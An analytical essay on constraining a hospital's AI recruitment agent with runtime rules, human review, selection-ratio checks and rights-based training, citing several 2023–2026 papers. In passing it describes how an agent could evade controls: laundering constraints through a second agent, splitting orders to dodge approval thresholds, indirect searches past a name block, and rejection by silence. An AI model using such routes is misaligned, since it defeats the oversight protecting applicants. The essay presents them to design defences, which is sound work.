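If the hospital instead allowed general searches and blocked only those containing an applicant's name, the agent could easily get around the block, even by accident. A search combining "ward sister" with the name of a small hospital and a year may find the applicant without naming her. With a list of permitted addresses, the runtime doesn't have to recognise every way of describing someone.

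The agent might also ask a second agent to run the search. Besanson calls this "constraint laundering" if the second agent lacks the restriction. In his solution, the second agent inherits every constraint it has enough information to check, and the software that delegates the task checks the others before delegating it.

The rule covers only what the agent looks up. If a CV shows a two-year gap, the model may infer that the applicant had a child without making any web request that the rule could check. The hospital has to address this when it designs the ranking, for example by withholding dates that the job criteria don't require.

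### A rejection that someone can challenge

A right to a remedy is broader than any single action that software can allow or block. The hospital therefore has to identify the parts that a runtime can secure. A person with authority should see a rejection before it goes out, the applicant should learn how to challenge it, and the evidence should still exist when she does. The first and third parts fit into one SARC record:

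```
AUTHOR'S ILLUSTRATION, USING SARC'S FIELDS

SOURCE           right to an effective remedy; hospital policy
CLASS            escalation
PREDICATE        the agent proposes to send a rejection
CHECKPOINT       before the message leaves
RESPONSE         hold it and send the file to the named reviewer;
                 if there is no answer in three working days,
                 keep holding and alert the head of recruitment
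OPERATING POINT  every rejection, whatever the score
RECORD           criteria, scores, sources and the reviewer's
                 decision, until the time for a challenge ends
```

A separate hard constraint can refuse any rejection that lacks the reviewer's name and instructions for a challenge.

Besanson wants the runtime to refuse an action whenever nobody answers in time. This is fairly safe for a purchase, but in hiring, an unsent rejection leaves the applicant waiting, and an unsent invitation may mean she misses the interview. The hospital should therefore choose the timeout default separately for each kind of message.

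The rule also misses rejection by silence. An agent could leave an applicant at the bottom of the list and never propose a message, so the predicate would never be true. The runtime should therefore block the vacancy from closing until every application has a reviewed outcome.

If 200 people apply and the agent selects 48, the reviewer has 152 rejections to check, or about 15 hours of work at six minutes each. The runtime can prove that he opened each file and clicked "approve", but not that he considered it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts let a dangerous command through. The hospital could measure the same problem by adding a few test files with known errors.

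Even a careful review may come too late if the hospital has already filled the post. The hospital could delay the final appointment until the deadline for challenges has passed, but a ward might then be short of a nurse for several weeks.

### What a selection ratio can trigger

Suppose the 200 applicants are 100 men and 100 women, and the agent selects 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. The runtime can calculate this ratio before any message leaves and pause the whole batch if it is below a threshold. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. EU law sets no such figure, so the hospital would have to choose and justify its own.

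The pause doesn't prove discrimination, because a gap at least this large would appear in about 6% of batches of this size even if men and women had the same chance of selection. In smaller batches, the ratio means very little. If 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women are selected, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

The ratio may also leave out a reason for the difference, such as more of the men holding a certificate that the job advertisement required. Someone would then have to decide whether the nursing job needs that certificate, which is a legal and practical question. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove fairness either, because the agent could reject every woman over 50 and still reach that ratio by selecting more younger women.

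This constraint therefore belongs in SARC's escalation class. The runtime stops the batch and gives the reviewer the scores, criteria and selection rates, and the reviewer investigates.

Calculating the ratio requires data on each applicant's sex, but Besanson's only entry on employment recommends blocking protected characteristics from the agent's inputs. It also recommends sending decisions on hiring, promotion and dismissal to a person. The hospital can follow both recommendations and still calculate the ratio if a separate component holds the characteristics and returns only the result. Removing them from the agent's inputs does not guarantee equal treatment, since first names, schools and career gaps can reveal much the same information.

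### Why proportionality resists a yes-or-no rule

Software can check whether an order exceeds €50,000 because the amount is part of the order, but a web request has no field showing whether the search is necessary and proportionate. Koch says that reducing such requirements to fixed rules would take "substantial normative simplification".

Human rights are hard to turn into rules a runtime can check because of how they are structured. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) explain in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* that most human rights are principles that a court weighs against each other in each case. If free speech conflicts with privacy, nobody can say in advance which right will prevail.

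A criminal-record check on a children's nurse and one on an accounts clerk would query the same database and produce the same kind of log entry. Whether each check is justified depends on whether the job involves contact with children, how old and how relevant an offence is, and whether references would be enough.

The hospital can make that judgement before deployment. Its lawyers, managers and staff representatives can list the checks that are justified for each type of post, with a reason and a review date. The runtime can then give a yes-or-no answer by looking up whether the list permits the check for that post, but only because people have already decided which checks are justified.

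The list won't cover every request. Suppose an applicant once worked at a clinic that closed after a scandal, and the agent proposes to read news reports about the scandal. The reports might show that she falsified records, or that she exposed the fraud. The runtime should hold the request until a person decides whether to allow it. If similar requests keep coming up, the hospital can add a rule for them to the next version of the list.

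Besanson warns against leaving such decisions to a second language model, because the check would inherit the unpredictability that it is supposed to limit.

### Errors in translation

A rule can misstate an obligation even when the log shows that the runtime followed it every time. If a hospital translates "do not discriminate by sex" as "delete the field for sex", the runtime can delete the field from every record while the agent continues to favour men's names. Besanson accepts that a system can be fully auditable against its rules and still break the law.

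His own example shows how much a translation can leave out. The predicate checks each order separately, so an agent could avoid the manager by splitting a €60,000 purchase into two orders of €30,000. The rolling limit wouldn't catch this either, because it takes effect only at €475,000.

One way to test a translation is to write test cases before the rule. Lawyers and applicants' representatives could describe 20 situations and the expected result for each, including those where the right answer is to ask a person. Engineers would then show that the rule gives the same results. This would apply Koch's criterion of preserved meaning.

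Two academic projects could help the drafters find cases they have missed. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues) describes an expert-validated test, still being built, of how well models reason about human rights. Its taxonomy classifies scenarios by the people affected, the type of obligation, and whether the failure lies in a structure, a process or an outcome. In hiring, a job criterion that shuts out disabled applicants is a structural failure, and no check on the agent's tool calls would find it. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *AI & Human Rights Index* links rights to legal instruments, sectors and vulnerable groups in machine-readable form. The index is designed for evaluating how AI systems affect rights, so drafters would still have to write the conditions and thresholds a runtime would check.

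Translations also go out of date. Besanson recommends giving every predicate and threshold an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history. If a court narrows the grounds for checking applicants' records, the hospital can then find the affected rules and see who has to change them.

### Controls that burden rights

The records an applicant needs to seek a remedy also expose her data. Koch's purchasing example requires every action that changes something to be replayable, and SARC's log includes the state before and after each action. For a recruitment agent, that state includes CVs. A literal implementation would therefore store a second copy of everything applicants submitted, which incident investigators could read.

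Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query to a model affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring how a company trains one. Logging refused requests is a particular problem. If the agent tried to search for an applicant's name and the word "pregnant", a log of the query would record exactly what the rule was meant to keep out. The illustrated privacy rule therefore omits the text of refused requests. For other requests, the log can point to the version of the CV in the personnel system, which has its own deletion date. However, nobody can replay the decision once the hospital has deleted the CV.

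Blocking can do as much harm as recording. If the hospital lets the agent check only domestic registers, the agent can't confirm the qualifications of nurses who trained abroad. It may then rank them lower, so a privacy rule would produce unequal treatment. A filter that blocks messages about health might stop an applicant from asking for a wheelchair-accessible interview room.

Besanson's economic model gives little weight to such over-blocking. In his illustration, wrongly blocking a valid action counts as a loss of 1 unit and missing a violation as a loss of 100. On those figures, leaving out reviewers' time, blocking 40 more valid actions per 1,000 is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.4 violations. That may be sensible for purchases, but if the blocked actions are checks of foreign nurses' licences, 40 people may lose a fair chance at a job. A rights assessment has to count them as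 possible victims rather than treat their loss as reduced output.

Some conflicts have no safe default. To show discrimination, a rejected applicant may ask for the scores and work histories of the applicants chosen over her. Disclosing these records would affect those applicants' privacy, while refusing might defeat her challenge. Besanson requires the organisation to set an order of priority in advance or the runtime to refer the case to a person, instead of letting the agent negotiate such conflicts.

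His suggested order puts regulatory constraints above contractual and operational ones. Privacy and equal treatment both come from law, so this order doesn't separate them. His tie-breaker would rank one above the other in every case, but human-rights law doesn't rank most rights that way. A better, narrower advance decision could be for the hospital to release the applicant's own scores, the criteria and anonymous figures for the whole group, and have a lawyer decide on anything more.

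### Training rights into the model

Runtime rules can stop only actions that someone has described in advance. In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026) propose training models to consider human rights, so that agents behave better in situations nobody anticipated. All three work at Google or Google DeepMind.

In one experiment, two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, judged 100 simulated agent failures using either a taxonomy based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one compiled from 8 government policies and 16 corporate guidelines. In one scenario, an agent overlooks a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that a surgical suture is patentable. Under the taxonomy compiled from policies and guidelines, the feedback was to add disclaimers and send the user to a patent attorney. Under the human-rights taxonomy,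 the feedback also covered patients who might lose access to an affordable device, and included suggestions such as humanitarian licensing.

The instructions for judging included two ideas from human-rights practice. The first is vulnerability, which calls for more caution when a mistake would affect disadvantaged people. The second is irremediability, or how hard a harm is to reverse. Both would be useful in hiring, where a wrong rejection can matter much more to someone whose residence permit depends on a job.

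The experiment shows that the choice of taxonomy changes the feedback. The researchers used the judging as a substitute for training a model, so they didn't test whether the feedback improves an agent. They leave conflicts between rights to future research. Like Besanson, they want rules that keep agents from balancing rights on their own.

Some evidence suggests that models are unreliable judges of rights. *UDHRBench* (2026) put 1,124 questions to four models, and people rated all 4,496 answers. Most of the bad answers accepted human rights in principle but justified violations by appealing to efficiency, risk management, scientific neutrality or probability. An agent that searches applicants' social media "to reduce the risk of a bad hire" would be reasoning the same way. When models rated the answers, they resolved ambiguous cases differently, and giving them examples changed these differences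 but didn't remove them. *UDHRBench* concludes that model raters can't replace human experts.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues tested eleven models on 1,152 scenarios in eight languages and found systematic biases in the limits on rights that the models accept. If a developer used one of these models to grade another during training, the grader could pass on its biases.

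Better judges wouldn't solve every problem. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can't teach an agent to stay within its authority if its input doesn't show what that authority is. Suppose one applicant has agreed to a reference check and another hasn't, but the model receives the same text about both. It will treat them alike, however well its developer trained it. A runtime that reads the consent record can tell the applicants apart.

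### Negative rights as constraints

Bajgar and Horenovsky would base constraints only on negative rights, which protect people from interference. Positive rights entitle people to things such as education or health care, and the two researchers see the state as the natural provider. Negative rights suit constraints because they limit how an AI system pursues its task without determining what the task is. Bajgar and Horenovsky also expect countries to agree more easily on protecting life, bodily safety and property from AI than on a complete set of human values.

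Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behaviour as compatible with human rights if a specified system of courts would judge it so. An AI system would learn to predict that judgment and drop risky plans before acting. More than 60,000 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights alone could serve as training material, though past cases mostly concern people, governments and companies. They present this as a way to frame the problem, not as a technical solution.

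They allow some risk, because almost every plan has a tiny chance of violating a right and a system that accepted no risk could almost never act. They set the penalty for a violation at *R*/*p*, where *R* is the most reward the agent can earn from its task and *p* is the highest probability of violation it should accept. With *R* = 10 and *p* = 0.001, the penalty is 10,000. A plan with a 0.002 chance of a violation then has an expected penalty of 20, which is more than the agent could earn. A plan with a 0.0005 chance has an expected penalty of 5, so the agent may still choose it.

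Besanson uses almost the same arithmetic to argue against relying on penalties. If a risky action earns a reward of *G* when it goes well and incurs a penalty of *M* when it causes a violation, an agent that maximises its expected reward prefers it to doing nothing whenever the probability of a violation is below *G*/(*G* + *M*). However large the penalty, the agent will still accept some small risk of a violation. He concludes that hard constraints must stay outside the reward.

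Both arguments are sound, but they suit different obligations. A runtime can detect a request to an unapproved website, so the hospital can forbid such requests outright. Nobody can identify every privacy violation with certainty, so a system meant to avoid them all needs a risk threshold. A ban still leaves some risk, because the check can miss a request.

For the recruitment agent, negative rights would cover intrusive searches and perhaps discriminatory rejections. They only partly cover the right to a remedy. A constraint can stop the agent from deleting evidence or hiding how to challenge a decision, but the hospital still has to appoint a reviewer and give him enough time. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) made a related proposal to formally define breaches of the Universal Declaration instead of having systems learn human values. The list of permitted lookups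 is a small example of such a definition and works because it covers one action in one setting.

### What each approach can guarantee

| Approach | Possible guarantee | What can defeat it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime rules | A described action can't happen if every route passes a working check | A wrong rule, an unchecked route, or a deployer who switches the check off | A simulation of purchasing |
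| Rights-based training | None for a particular action, though harmful proposals may become rarer | Unfamiliar situations, later retraining, biased judges | 100 simulated failures, with no trained model |
| Learned prediction of negative-rights violations | At best, a limit on the probability of a violation | Poor estimates of risk, or cases unlike those the courts have decided | A proposal without a working system |

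*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that the tendencies a model learns in training can fail silently, whereas people can observe violations of the limits set by runtime rules. This is a strong reason to use rules for actions someone can describe in advance. But a rule that translates an obligation badly can also fail silently, as the rule that deletes the field for sex does.

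The guarantee also depends on who controls the runtime. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing models in use and found that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can persist. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The hospital is much less powerful, but it can still edit its own list of permitted websites. Applicants therefore need an outside auditor or regulator to restrain the hospital, since a runtime rule restrains only the agent.

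Training is still useful for cases that the rules don't describe. Suppose an applicant writes that she left her last job to escape a violent colleague and asks the hospital not to contact anyone there. A model trained to consider vulnerability may flag the danger and refer the decision to the reviewer. If it misses her request and proposes a reference check, a runtime that requires her recorded consent will block the check.
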